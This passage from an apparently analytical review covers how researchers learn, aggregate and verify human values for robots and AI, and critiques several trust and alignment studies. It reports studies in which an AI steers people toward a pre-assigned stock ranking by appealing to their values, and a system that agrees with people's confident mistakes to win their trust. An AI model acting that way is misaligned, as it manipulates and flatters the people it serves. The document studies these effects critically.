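To learn the weights, the program starts with a guess and calculates how an agent with those weights would behave. It compares how often this hypothetical agent and the real one take each action in each state, changes the weights to reduce the difference, and repeats.

The researchers tested the method on two simulations. In the first, a firefighter in a burning high-rise balances professionalism, which means following good practice, against proximity, which means saving as many lives as possible whatever the danger. The program learned the meanings from 10,000 comparisons. In the second, drivers cross a network of 714 road segments based on Shanghai and care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. Here the program had 7,000 comparisons. The learned meanings ordered at least 98.7% of test pairs correctly for the firefighter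 and all of them for the drivers. The weights were harder to recover:

| Simulated agent | True weights | Learned weights | Test pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter (professionalism, proximity) | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.401, 0.601 | 99.3% |
| Driver (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| Driver | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
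| Driver | 0.33, 0, 0.67 | 0.409, 0.017, 0.574 | 98.1% |

The learned policies chose the same routes as the real drivers, apart from ties, even when the weights were wrong. Roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so several sets of weights explain the same trips. The driver in the second row does not care about sustainability, but the program gives it a weight of about 15%. This error is harmless if the program only predicts routes on this network, but it would matter if the driver bought an electric car or if a city used the weights to work out what its residents value.

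The tests were also easier than real life. In the road simulation, the network's inputs were fuel use, comfort cost and travel time, the same three quantities that defined the values, so learning what "sustainability" means only required picking one of them. A formula replaced the experts and gave exact degrees. When learning the weights, the program used each agent's complete policy, not a sample of its trips. The researchers have not yet tested the method on real sequences of decisions, and they acknowledge that a multicultural society may not share one meaning for each value. Billhardt (2026) proposes clustering algorithms for a whole society of agents, on the grounds that value systems are diverse but show patterns among groups.

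### Three people, one number

Once each person has a value system, a group still needs a way to combine them. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, look for the numbers that minimise disagreement:

disagreement = [w₁·|x₁ − x|ᵖ + w₂·|x₂ − x|ᵖ + …]^(1/p)

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the members' numbers, x is the group's number, and each w is a member's influence. The exponent p sets how much large disagreements count compared with small ones. This is an ℓp-regression problem, which a standard algorithm can solve for any p from 1 upwards.

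Suppose three people with equal influence give quiet a weight of 0, 0 and 1. With p = 1, the disagreement is 2x + (1 − x) = 1 + x, which is smallest at x = 0. With p = 2, the program minimises 2x² + (1 − x)², which gives 1/3. As p approaches infinity, only the largest disagreement counts, and the best x is halfway between the extremes:

| Exponent | Group's weight for quiet | Sum of the three distances | Largest distance |
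|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (median) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| p = 2 (mean) | 1/3 | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| p = ∞ (midpoint) | 1/2 | 3/2 | 1/2 |

Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian, because it minimises the total distance, and p = ∞ egalitarian, because it minimises the distance for whoever is furthest from the result. They link the egalitarian version to John Rawls's principle of judging a society from the position of its worst-off member.

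Both labels are too strong. The median maximises total welfare only if people's losses grow in proportion to distance. If losses grow with the square of the distance, the mean maximises it instead. The "worst-off" person is the one furthest from the consensus, who need not be badly off in any other way. That person could be a millionaire with unusual opinions rather than a poor patient with average ones.

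The choice of p also affects whether people have a reason to be honest, because the rules most sensitive to outliers reward people for exaggerating their preferences. Suppose the third person wants a weight of 0.6 but claims to want 1. This moves the mean from 0.2 to 0.33 and the midpoint from 0.3 to 0.5, both closer to 0.6, while the median stays at 0.

### A consensus for 34 countries

Lera-Leri and colleagues tried their method on 34 countries in the European Values Study, using the values of religiosity and permissiveness. Besides the two extremes, they used a middle exponent whose result is equally far from both. The table gives the consensus weight for religiosity, where 0.5 means indifference. Its last two columns put their consensus numbers into the formula that Serramia and colleagues use to select norms, where a negative score means banning adoption by same-sex couples:

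| Exponent | Religiosity, countries equal | Religiosity, by population | Permitting adoption, countries equal | Permitting adoption, by population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 0.50 | 0.44 | −0.17 | 0.11 |
| Middle | 0.54 | 0.51 | −0.13 | −0.04 |
| p = ∞ | 0.58 | 0.58 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

Only one of the six combinations would permit adoption. The egalitarian rule would ban adoption because it accommodates countries with unusual average opinions rather than the couples the law affects. Influence drops out of the formula when p is infinite, so Georgia counts as much as Germany. The figure of 0.58 is just the midpoint between Georgia's 0.94 and the Czech Republic's 0.22.

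Some of the published numbers are also arbitrary. With p = 1 and equal countries, Lera-Leri and colleagues report a weight of 0.504 and conclude that religiosity is narrowly preferred. But 17 countries lean each way, so any number between Lithuania's 0.48 and Russia's 0.51 fits equally well. With p = ∞, the data determine only the most disputed number, permissiveness's judgement of adoption, where Azerbaijan and Iceland are furthest apart. Religiosity's judgement of divorce could be anywhere from about −0.21 to 0.27 without increasing the largest disagreement, so whether the consensus judgement is negative depends on how the program breaks ties.

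### The order of combination

Sierra and colleagues point out that a group's result can depend on whether the group combines scores across people first or across values first, unless everybody uses plain averages.

Suppose two nurses score a new rule for the robot. One gives it 1 for speed and −0.6 for quiet, and the other gives it −0.6 for speed and 1 for quiet. Each nurse judges a rule by its worst score, so both reject this one at −0.6, and averaging their verdicts also gives −0.6. If the ward instead averages the nurses' scores for each value first, it gets 0.2 for both speed and quiet. The worst score is then 0.2, so the ward adopts a rule that both nurses reject.

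Averaging can cause a similar problem when a program combines the weights and the judgements separately, as Lera-Leri and colleagues do. For example, one nurse might care only about quiet and think a plan is slightly good for quiet (0.2) but terrible for speed (−1), while another cares only about speed and thinks the plan is slightly good for speed (0.2) but terrible for quiet (−1). Both support the plan. On average, however, they give each value a weight of 0.5 and a judgement of −0.4, so the combined value system opposes it. This happens because each nurse's judgement about the value they don't care about counts as much as the other nurse's.

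Abia and colleagues suggest avoiding such results by choosing the value system whose preferences over actions are closest to the members' own. They have not yet built this method, and they expect it to suit decisions with few options.

### Compromise or deliberation?

Abia and colleagues also criticise ℓp-regression for averaging opposing interpretations of the same value. Suppose two people both rank security first, but one thinks it requires widespread gun ownership and the other strict gun control. Their consensus would put security first and be neutral about guns, which represents neither of them. A program could leave out values that people interpret too differently, produce separate consensuses for different groups, or split "security" into public and private security. Someone has to choose among these options, and the people concerned are better placed than a solver to judge whether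 they mean different things by the same word.

One reason to favour deliberation is that people who discuss a decision may discover arguments they had overlooked and agree to a compromise, rather than have a formula impose one. Osman and d'Inverno treat computing a group's values and helping its members agree on them as separate research problems. They cite work on water policy in which discussing different groups' values helped resolve conflicts.

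Deliberation has its own problems. The same people may reach a different result on another day, confident speakers can dominate, and discussion can push a group towards conformity or extremes. It also takes time that many people do not have. Abia and colleagues count Paris's participatory budget, in which citizens propose and vote on public projects, among the most successful, yet only about 6.5% of the city's population took part in 2023. Survey data could represent the rest. Abia and colleagues report a study in which a budget that combined participants' votes with a value system for the whole society largely satisfied both participants and non-participants.

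Using a formula still involves a political decision, because somebody has to choose the exponent p. Abia and colleagues suggest that an organiser might choose p = 1 to reduce the influence of a small group that wants to undermine the process. The same choice can also silence a minority with a legitimate complaint. At a minimum, a group should require the organiser to fix p and the tie-breaking rule before seeing whom they favour, and to explain them to the people they will bind.

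Some methods combine the two approaches. In the Delphi method, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again over several rounds. To avoid one fixed compromise, Freedman (2026) proposes using models of individual people's preferences as a jury that votes on an AI system's possible outputs. Developers update the jury as values change. This fits McKinlay and colleagues' definition of value alignment as an ongoing process that has to balance the conflicting demands of different groups. The jury still needs a voting rule, and somebody has to decide whom it represents.

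Evidence could settle much of the debate over whether to compute a compromise or have people deliberate, but not whether people have a right to argue about the rules they live under. Researchers could randomly assign similar groups to receive a computed compromise, to deliberate, or to deliberate and then compute one. They could then ask the people who lost, and those who never took part, whether they accept the result. Running several panels from the same population would show how much the outcome of deliberation depends on who takes part.

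Such a trial could also measure the gap between the results for p = 1 and p = ∞ before and after discussion. Abia and colleagues cite evidence that people who fail to agree can still come to agree on what they disagree about, which makes their views easier to combine. If discussion brought people's numbers close together, every exponent would give nearly the same answer, but the choice of exponent would matter even more if discussion drove the numbers apart.

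## Does matching a person's goals improve the team?

Methods for learning people's values are based on the assumption that a robot becomes a better teammate by adopting those values. In a 2024 chapter, Bhat and colleagues point out that hardly anyone had tested this. They note that agents that adapt to people have improved team performance in earlier studies, and that a robot that responds to a person may earn more trust, but also that the person's priorities may not be the best ones for the task. The evidence is thin. In their review, McKinlay and colleagues describe only two studies in which people explored or interacted with a system to assess its alignment.

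### Three advisers for one soldier

Shreyas Bhat, X. Jessie Yang and their co-authors tested the assumption with a video game. The participant plays a soldier who searches 40 sites in a town for gunmen. At each site, a drone reports the probability that a gunman is inside. A software agent, which the researchers call the robot, then recommends either going straight in or sending an armoured vehicle first, and the participant decides. The vehicle takes about 15 seconds to deploy, and a soldier who meets a gunman without it loses 5 points of health. Nobody tells participants how to weigh health against time, so they use their own priorities, unlike the commanders in the scout game.

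The robot scores each outcome by the health and time it costs, with a weight of w on health and 1 − w on time. There are three versions:

- The non-learner has fixed weights and assumes that the person shares them.
- The non-adaptive learner estimates the person's weights and uses them to predict the person's trust and choices, but still recommends what is best by its own fixed weights.
- The adaptive learner estimates the person's weights and adopts them.

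The robot models the person's trust as a number between 0 and 1 that follows a beta distribution, whose average is α / (α + β). A recommendation succeeds if, by the person's weights, it turns out at least as well as the alternative would have. Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. In an invented example, α is 6 and β is 4, so average trust is 0.6. If a success adds 1 and a failure adds 2, one success would raise average trust to 0.64, and one failure would instead lower it to 0.5.

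The robot expects the person to follow a recommendation a with this probability:

P(follow) = t + (1 − t)·q(a)

The person either trusts the robot and follows its recommendation, or decides alone and picks action a with probability q(a), given by the Boltzmann model. After each choice, the robot updates its estimate of w by Bayes' rule.

Suppose the robot considers w = 0.7 and w = 0.3 equally likely, trust is 0.5, and the drone reports a 60% chance of a gunman. In Bhat and colleagues' simulations, an injury and a deployment each carry a penalty of 10 units, and the rationality coefficient is 1. A person with w = 0.7 who decides alone then sends the vehicle 77% of the time, while a person with w = 0.3 almost never does. If the robot recommends going straight in and the person sends the vehicle anyway, the probability that w = 0.7 rises to 99%. If the robot recommends the vehicle and the person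 agrees, the probability rises only to 64%, because a person who trusts the robot might have accepted either recommendation. At a trust of 0.9, it rises to just 52%, so the robot learns very little from the agreement of people who trust it.

### What the students reported

Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, had 12 engineering students complete one mission with each of the three robots, in varying order. The students rated their trust after every site and filled in a longer trust questionnaire after each mission. The adaptive robot scored significantly higher than both others on the questionnaire, but clearly beat only the non-learner on the ratings during the mission. Students also agreed with the adaptive robot's recommendations more often. The study did not measure team performance, although its conclusion mentions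 a "performance improvement".

*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) reports two larger experiments with the same three robots. The first had 30 students, and the robot's initial estimate came from earlier players of the game, who mostly leaned towards saving health. The second had 24 students, and the robot started by treating every weight as equally likely.

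| Average result | Informed start: non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner | Uninformed start: non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust during the mission (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Trust after the last site (0–1) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Trust questionnaire (0–100) | 74.2 | 71.1 | 68.3 | 34.5 | 35.0 | 60.6 |
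| Agreements (out of 40) | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on the robot (1–7) | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Workload (0–100) | 36.9 | 34.5 | 39.0 | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Team performance (0–100) | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

With an informed start, the only significant difference was that students were less willing to rely on the adaptive robot than on the non-learner. Bhat and Shi suggest that the adaptive robot's small adjustments made it seem unpredictable. The study used seven measures, so the difference could also be due to chance.

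When the robots started uninformed, the adaptive robot did significantly better on every measure except team performance. Students also felt less frustrated with it and thought they had performed better. The non-adaptive learner did no better than the robot that learned nothing, so learning a person's goals without acting on them gained almost no trust.

Bhat and Shi conclude that matching helps only when the robot lacks a good initial estimate, but the table suggests a slightly different reading. Average trust in the non-learner was 0.73 in one experiment and 0.42 in the other. A better starting point for learning cannot explain that gap, because this robot does not learn, so its fixed weights must have differed too. The earlier paper confirms that with an uninformed start, the researchers set the fixed weights from the same uniform distribution, which averages 0.5, although most people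 in the game care more about health. Trust in the adaptive robot differed much less between the experiments. So badly chosen goals hurt trust, and a robot with sensible average goals did about as well as one that learned each person's goals.

The evidence also comes from fewer people than the three papers suggest. The chapter's user study had the same 24 participants as the second experiment, and the 12 in the first paper may be among them. All were students at the University of Michigan.

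### When matched goals still lose trust

The chapter adds simulations that varied both the weights and the danger. When 30% of sites had gunmen, mismatched weights reduced trust only slightly. When 70% did, a cautious simulated person soon lost trust in a reckless robot. Bhat and colleagues conclude that matching matters for trust only when the risk is high, and say that their user study confirms the simulations. But 23 of the 40 sites in that study had gunmen, and no group played a safer version, so the study tested only the high-risk half of the claim. The simulated people are also programmed to lose trust whenever a recommendation turns out badly by their own weights, so a link between matching and trust is partly built in.

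More surprisingly, trust was generally low when both the person and the robot were extremely cautious. Leaving aside effects on future trust, the simulation's penalties make the vehicle worthwhile whenever the chance of a gunman exceeds (1 − w)/w. For someone with w = 0.95, that threshold is about 5%. The drone's readings for empty sites cluster around 10%, so the robot recommends the vehicle nearly everywhere. The robot chooses this policy for its expected results, but the person sees one empty building after another and counts each as wasted time. Bhat and colleagues therefore suggest matching the person's goals only partly, though they have not yet worked out how.

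### More trust, same results

The team performance score combined the percentages of health and time remaining, using the weights each student had stated before the mission. A robot that adopted the students' goals therefore did not significantly improve performance, even when measured by the students' own priorities. A University of Michigan press release, *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives* (2024), nevertheless said that both trust and team performance improve.

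The null result is weak evidence that matching has no effect. In the second experiment, the adaptive robot's teams scored 5.7 points more than the non-learner's. If that were the true difference, and students' scores in two missions had a correlation of 0.5, a study of 24 people would have about a one-in-three chance of detecting it. A four-in-five chance would require about 75 people.

Bhat and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the scores were similar because the drone gave students enough information to decide for themselves, so they made much the same choices whatever the robot recommended. If so, students agreed more with the adaptive robot because its advice moved towards their choices. Agreement is then a poor measure of reliance, meaning how much the advice changed what students did.

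Matching a person's goals may affect performance more when the robot acts than when it advises. In a short paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), Mason Smith and Wenlong Zhang report a study in which 38 people played pursuit games with a robot that assumed, rightly or wrongly, that they were risk-averse or risk-seeking. When the robot assumed wrongly, the team earned lower rewards and succeeded less often, and people trusted the robot less. The researchers induced these attitudes to risk by telling people different things about the penalties, and excluded eight who did not respond as intended. In simulations for *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind* (Smith and Zhang, 2025), a robot that adapted to its partner's unknown attitude to risk also improved the team's performance. *Learning Human-Aware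 Robot Policies for Adaptive Assistance* (2024) found that mismatched rewards reduced success when a simulated robot fed a person. None of these studies repeats the Michigan experiment, and no other group appears to have done so.

Trust can improve results when distrust leads people to interfere. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), a robot arm moved objects while a person could step in. A robot that planned with a model of trust earned that trust without changing its goals, by moving safe objects such as plastic bottles first and a fragile glass last. People intervened on the glass 71% less often than with a robot that planned without the model, and the team performed better.

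People can also rely on an AI more without trusting it more. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) had 240 people rank three comparable stocks, discuss them with an AI, and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance. When it framed its arguments around a person's circumstances and values, 59% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35% when it did not, but they did not rate the AI as more trustworthy or correct. The appeal to their values moved them towards a recommendation that had nothing to do with those values. The review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) reports that assertive wording also increased reliance but not trust.

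People may not prefer the teammate that most improves team performance. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, had people collect moving targets with AI teammates. When targets were scarce, the teammate that ignored the person's intentions produced the best team score, but people chose it in only 20% of pairings. They preferred teammates that took fewer of their targets and left the person's and teammate's scores more equal. One considerate teammate produced almost as high a team score as the best and was chosen in 65% of its pairings, so a team can sometimes have a partner people like without giving up much performance.

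Showing people the goals a robot has inferred for them does not always help either. In *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025) showed some of 279 participants the goals that an AI helper inferred they might be pursuing. This made no significant difference to performance, satisfaction or workload, though participants' written answers suggested that it helped them adapt to the AI.

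### When should a robot not match?

A person can have sensible goals and still misjudge the danger. The Michigan robot would misread such a person, because it attributes cautious choices to a high weight on health. Suppose somebody with w = 0.65 thinks the drone is unreliable and treats its reading of 20% as 60%. This person will tend to send the vehicle, which at a true 20% would make sense only for someone with w above 0.83. The robot would then adopt a priority the person doesn't hold. It would do better to question the person's estimate of the danger, not their goals. Whether it should ever override a person who insists is a separate question, and theorists have made a case for disobedience.

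Matching is also risky when it leads people to trust a robot more than its abilities justify. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) studied 1,000 people and found that they judged assistants who shared their opinions to be more competent as well as more trustworthy. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), the simulated team with an unreliable robot had the highest trust and the worst performance.

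Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, treat this as a trade-off. In their model, people ignore advice when they feel confident. When they are unsure, they follow it with a probability equal to how often the AI agrees with them in the confident cases. Suppose that in unsure cases the AI is right 90% of the time and the person 60%. If the AI always agreed with the person's confident judgements, the person would always follow its advice when unsure, and the team would be right in 90% of the unsure cases. If the AI contradicted 30% of the confident judgements, the person would follow its advice only 70% of the time, and the team would be right in 81% of the unsure cases.

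Amin and colleagues therefore switch between two models, one trained to agree with confident people and one trained to be right where people are unsure. This raised team accuracy by up to 9% over an ordinary AI in a test that used real people's accuracy and confidence but a formula to decide when they took advice. However, the system gains trust partly by agreeing with confident mistakes. A nurse who is sure of the wrong dose needs an adviser that objects, but the researchers assume the nurse would never listen.

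When people disagree, a robot cannot match everyone's goals. A ward robot that drives slowly for the night nurse and fast for the manager might please both, but patients could not predict its behavior. The Michigan studies involved one person at a time, and *Modeling and Evaluating Trust Dynamics in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2024) notes that researchers have rarely considered trust when assigning tasks in larger teams.

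### An experiment that could decide it

A better version of the soldier game would make the advice matter, for example by showing the drone's reading only to the robot. Each participant would play with four robots: one that learns the participant's weights, one that has them from the start, one with the average weights of earlier players, and one with the weights of another participant chosen at random. If the first two did equally well, the benefit would come from having the right goals rather than from adapting. If the robot with average weights did as well as those two, there would be little reason to learn each person's goals.

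Some missions should be safe and others dangerous, and some participants should receive misleading information about the danger, so that a robot that copies their choices does worse than one that shares their goals. Participants should choose both before and after hearing the robot's advice, so that the researchers can directly measure how much they rely on it. The researchers should score performance by the weights the participant gives each goal and also by weights that the mission's planners fix in advance.

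The robots should also sometimes give reasons, because students may have trusted the adaptive robot for agreeing with them, whatever its goals were. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) separates agreement on decisions from agreement on reasons by using three advisers, which match a person's decision and reasons, only the decision, or only the reasons. If matched goals raised trust but neither performance score, even with a few hundred participants who needed the advice, designers would have to justify matching by something other than the team's results.

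## Can a short test show that a robot's objective is right?

A hospital that wants its robots to share the nurses' priorities needs a way to check that they do. Brown and colleagues propose value alignment verification, which is similar to a driving test. A tester gives the robot a short, fixed set of questions that can be used on any robot, whoever built it. Watching a robot at work for a year would put patients at risk, and the year might not include a fire or a blocked exit. Verification can also take far fewer questions than inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover a whole reward function, because the tester only needs to know whether the robot's objective is good enough.

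### How much loss to allow

Few robots will be exactly aligned, so Brown and colleagues also define a weaker standard. A policy π is ε-aligned with a person if:

V\*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for every state s

Under the person's reward function, V\*(s) is the highest expected long-run reward that any policy could achieve from state s, and V^π(s) is the expected long-run reward of the robot's policy from s. Exact alignment is the case where ε = 0.

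The standard is strict because it applies to every state. A robot that behaves perfectly except when somebody blocks a fire exit still fails if its mistake there reduces value by more than ε, however rarely it happens. The best test is the smallest set of questions that keeps both the chance that a misaligned robot passes and the chance that an aligned one fails within chosen limits.

Brown and colleagues assume that the robot is rational so that they can prove something about its objective with a few questions. They assume that it always takes an action that maximises its own long-run reward, and that its reward function uses the same features as the person's, perhaps with different weights. A tester can then use the weights to predict how the robot will behave in situations that nobody has tried.

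Checking whether the person's best policy is also optimal under the robot's reward function is too weak a test. Every policy is optimal under a reward of zero everywhere, so a robot with all-zero weights would pass and could then follow any policy.

### Three routes across an island

One of Brown and colleagues' examples is an island on a grid, where the robot has to reach a green cell. The person's reward is 50 for green, −1 for each white cell (land) and −50 for each blue cell (water). The following version is simplified and uses invented numbers, including the two robots' weights for green, white and blue. The robot chooses once among three routes, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

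| Route | Cells | Person (50, −1, −50) | Robot A (10, −2, −30) | Robot B (50, −20, −50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry path | 5 white, 1 green | 45 | 0 | −50 |
| Shortcut | 2 white, 1 blue, 1 green | −2 | −24 | −40 |
| Wandering about | 8 white | −8 | −16 | −160 |

The person wants the dry path. Two questions are enough to test a robot here: does it prefer the dry path to the shortcut, and does it prefer the dry path to wandering about? If g, w and b are its weights for green, white and blue, the right answers mean that:

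g + 5w > g + 2w + b, so 3w > b

g + 5w > 8w, so g > 3w

Any robot whose weights satisfy both inequalities will take the dry path. Robot A passes, although its weights are quite different from the person's. Robot B fails the first question. Its weights rank the three kinds of cell in the same order as the person's, but they penalize walking so heavily that it wades through the water. That route scores 47 lower than the dry path by the person's reward function, so Robot B is ε-aligned only for an ε of at least 47.

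The inequalities have to be strict. If ties counted, the all-zero robot would satisfy them, and so would a robot with weights of 50, −10 and −30, which scores the dry path and the shortcut both at 0. The dry path is optimal for this second robot too, but it might still take the shortcut through the water.

In a larger world, the same idea requires one inequality for each state s, each best action a and each worse action b:

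w′ · [Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)] > 0

Here w′ is the list of the robot's weights. Φ(s, a) lists how much of each feature the robot can expect in the long run, with later amounts discounted, if it takes action a in state s and then follows the person's best policy. The weights that satisfy every inequality form a region that Brown and colleagues call the aligned reward polytope. A robot whose weights lie in this region would do worse by its own weights if it departed from the person's best policy, so that policy is optimal for it too. Because the inequalities are strict, the robot never takes an action that the person considers worse.

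Many of the inequalities are redundant. A program tests each one by removing it and checking whether weights that satisfy the others could still violate it. On the full island, this leaves two preference questions. One tests whether the robot would rather finish on green than visit more white cells, and the other tests whether it would rather cross white cells than blue ones.

Although passing the test proves alignment under the assumptions, a robot outside the region may still be aligned. Suppose a nurse doesn't mind whether the robot uses the east or the west corridor, but wants it to stay out of the middle one. A robot that prefers east to middle and middle to west will always go east, so it never does anything the nurse dislikes. It still fails the test, which requires it to prefer both acceptable corridors to the middle one.

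### What a tester can ask

The number of questions depends on what the robot can report about itself. If the reward function has k features, Brown and colleagues find the following:

| The tester can ask for | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| The robot's weights | 1 |
| Its reward in a chosen state | At most k |
| The long-run value it expects from a state or an action | At most k(d + 1), where d is the largest number of states that one action can lead to |
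| Its preference between two paths | A number that grows only logarithmically with the precision required |
| The action it would take in a state | No finite number proves exact alignment |

The second and third rows reduce to the first. Each reported reward gives the tester one equation in the unknown weights, so k independent equations are enough to find them all. The long-run value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so the tester can find a state's reward by subtraction. With three features and actions that can each lead to four states, this takes at most 15 questions. Preferences never reveal the weights exactly, but each answer rules out some possible weights.

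Actions are much weaker evidence, because a robot may choose them at random. A robot that takes the right action 99% of the time has a 37% chance of answering 100 questions in a row correctly, and adding more questions never reduces the chance of a perfect score to zero. Assuming that the robot is rational doesn't help, since any behaviour is rational for a robot whose reward is zero everywhere. If the tester could see the robot's probabilities for each action, rather than one action at a time, checking every state of a small world would give a definite answer.

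Often, though, actions are all that a tester can observe, for example when a manufacturer will not say how its robot works. Brown and colleagues therefore compare three ways to choose the states in which to ask for an action:

- The first uses critical states, but the person's reward function picks them instead of the robot's own estimates, so a robot cannot leave out an emergency that it fails to recognise.
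- The second borrows a method for teaching by demonstration. It finds a small set of paths that would teach the person's reward function to a learner, and asks the robot what it would do at each step.
- The third takes the inequalities that remain after removing the redundant ones and asks about the states they came from.

On the island, the third method's test covers just two states. The teaching method's test covers a path that starts near the water, including several states that add nothing, and the critical-state method's test includes many redundant questions.

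The researchers also ran the methods on random grids with 50 misaligned robots. Asking for weights or preferences caught all of them, as the theory predicts. Of the methods that use actions, teaching paths missed the fewest robots, while the third method needed fewer questions but missed more. The number of critical states grew with the size of the grid even when the reward function did not get more complex, and the results depended heavily on the threshold for calling a state critical. Since all the robots were misaligned, the experiment did not measure how often an aligned robot fails the test.

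### When the person cannot write down the reward

When a person cannot state their weights, Brown and colleagues use a program that asks them to compare pairs of paths and estimates the weights from their answers. The program drops questions whose two paths differ in estimated value by less than ε, because an acceptable robot might get those wrong. It also removes duplicate and redundant questions. The remaining questions form the test, and a robot passes if it gives the same answers as the person.

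Researchers tried this in a driving simulator where each question shows two possible paths for a car near another car. A simulated person with a hidden reward function answered 10, 25, 50 or 100 questions. The best tests built from these answers classified robots with 100% accuracy, and one needed only six of the 100 questions. Accuracy improved little beyond 50 answers.

For the 100% figure, a robot counted as aligned if it agreed with the simulated person on every qualifying question in a pool of more than 1,000. The figure therefore shows that answers to a few questions predicted the answers to many similar ones. The researchers did not check how the cars would drive in traffic. They tried 51 values of ε with each number of questions, and the figure describes the best tests rather than a typical one.

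In a pilot with real preferences, the test's accuracy peaked at 72%. The researchers aimed for an even mix of aligned and misaligned robots, so guessing would have scored about 50%. They supplied the preferences themselves, and labelled a robot aligned if the best path under its reward function looked reasonable to them. They call this labelling "unjustified", because a robot that drives sensibly on one path may do something terrible in a situation that doesn't occur on that path. The pilot suggests that the method can work with human answers, but 72% is too low for deciding which cars may drive. No trial with independent participants has yet shown whether other people's answers would do better.

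### Passing on one island and failing on the next

Passing the test shows only that the robot's objective is right in the environment the questions came from. Suppose the dry path on the constructed island grows from 5 white cells to 20 and nothing else changes. The person still wants the robot to take the dry path, which scores 30 for them, compared with −2 for the shortcut and −8 for wandering. Robot A, which passed the first test, now scores these three routes at −30, −24 and −16, so it wanders and never reaches the green cell.

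Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Julie Shah, proposes four measures of how well a person's and a robot's reward functions agree, and validates them in an experiment with people. A factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that explain how measures vary together, found two dimensions. Feature alignment is how similar the person's reward features and weights are to the robot's. Policy alignment is how similar their policies are. On the first island, Robot A had the right policy but the wrong weights. Policy alignment could be enough for a tester who cares about one fixed task, but a hospital that plans to move its robots to a new building also needs feature alignment.

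Sanneman's measures do not require direct access to the person's true reward function. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* to help engineers write reward functions for other people. They compare how a person ranks several kinds of behaviour with how a candidate reward function ranks them. Such scores can guide a designer towards a better reward function, but unlike the aligned region, they do not prove that a particular robot will act well. In *Do we use the Right Measure?*, Wilde and Alonso-Mora also warn about the limits of the measures researchers use to judge how well a robot has learned a user's reward.

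Brown and colleagues prove that a tester could cover an infinite family of environments with only two specially built ones. The proof starts by rescaling the person's rewards so that the worst state gets 0 and the best gets 1. In every other state, the robot can either stay forever or take a gamble that sends it permanently to the best state with probability α and to the worst state otherwise.

In the first environment, the gamble's chance α of reaching the best state is slightly below the person's reward for the current state, so the robot should stay. In the second, α is slightly above that reward, so the robot should gamble. The margin on each side is ε(1 − γ)/2, where γ is the discount factor. With ε = 1 and γ = 0.9, the margin is 0.05. If the person's reward for a state is 0.6, the robot should refuse a 55% chance of the best state and accept a 65% chance. If it does both, its own rescaled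 reward for that state must lie between 0.55 and 0.65. Two reward functions that are this close in every state cannot lead to a loss greater than ε.

The theorem covers environments that have the same states and reward function but may differ in their actions, where those actions lead and where the robot starts. The reward does not have to be a weighted sum of known features. The robot must be rational, and the tester must be able to build any environment and see the robot's complete policy in it. Asking "two questions" therefore means checking two complete policies, which in a world with 10,000 states would involve nearly 20,000 choices.

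The theorem also needs two conditions that its wording omits. First, the family needs an upper limit on the discount factor γ, which the theorem allows to vary, because the guarantee weakens as γ rises. A test that limits the loss to 1 at γ = 0.9 limits it only to 10 at γ = 0.99. Second, the robot must not be indifferent to everything, because the proof divides by the difference between its highest and lowest rewards, which would then be zero. An indifferent robot, which was also the exception to the simplest test, could happen to make every right choice in both environments and then do anything elsewhere.

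### A rational robot with shared features

The assumption of rationality lets a tester infer behaviour from weights, but a real robot with perfect weights could still enter the water because its map is wrong or its planning program stopped before finding the dry path. Questions about preferences would not reveal either fault. The allowance for ε helps when the weights are slightly wrong, but does little about errors in mapping or planning. A hospital would therefore need to test how well a robot navigates as well as its preferences.

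Brown and colleagues consider the shared features their biggest assumption. A test that covers only speed and quiet cannot show whether a robot's objective is right if its reward also depends on something else. They reply that a neural network can learn complicated functions to use as features, and that some robots can detect when their features fail to explain a person's behavior and ask for new ones. They add that an imperfect set of features may still produce a useful approximate test. The driving pilot gives this last point some support, because participants judged what they saw on a screen while the test used a fixed list of features.

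The person's reward function can be wrong too. If a nurse forgets to mention that a patient's door must stay clear, robots that block it will pass the test. The test compares a robot with what the tester has expressed, and a short test based on a few dozen answers gives the tester little chance to notice an omission.

### A robot that knows it is taking a test

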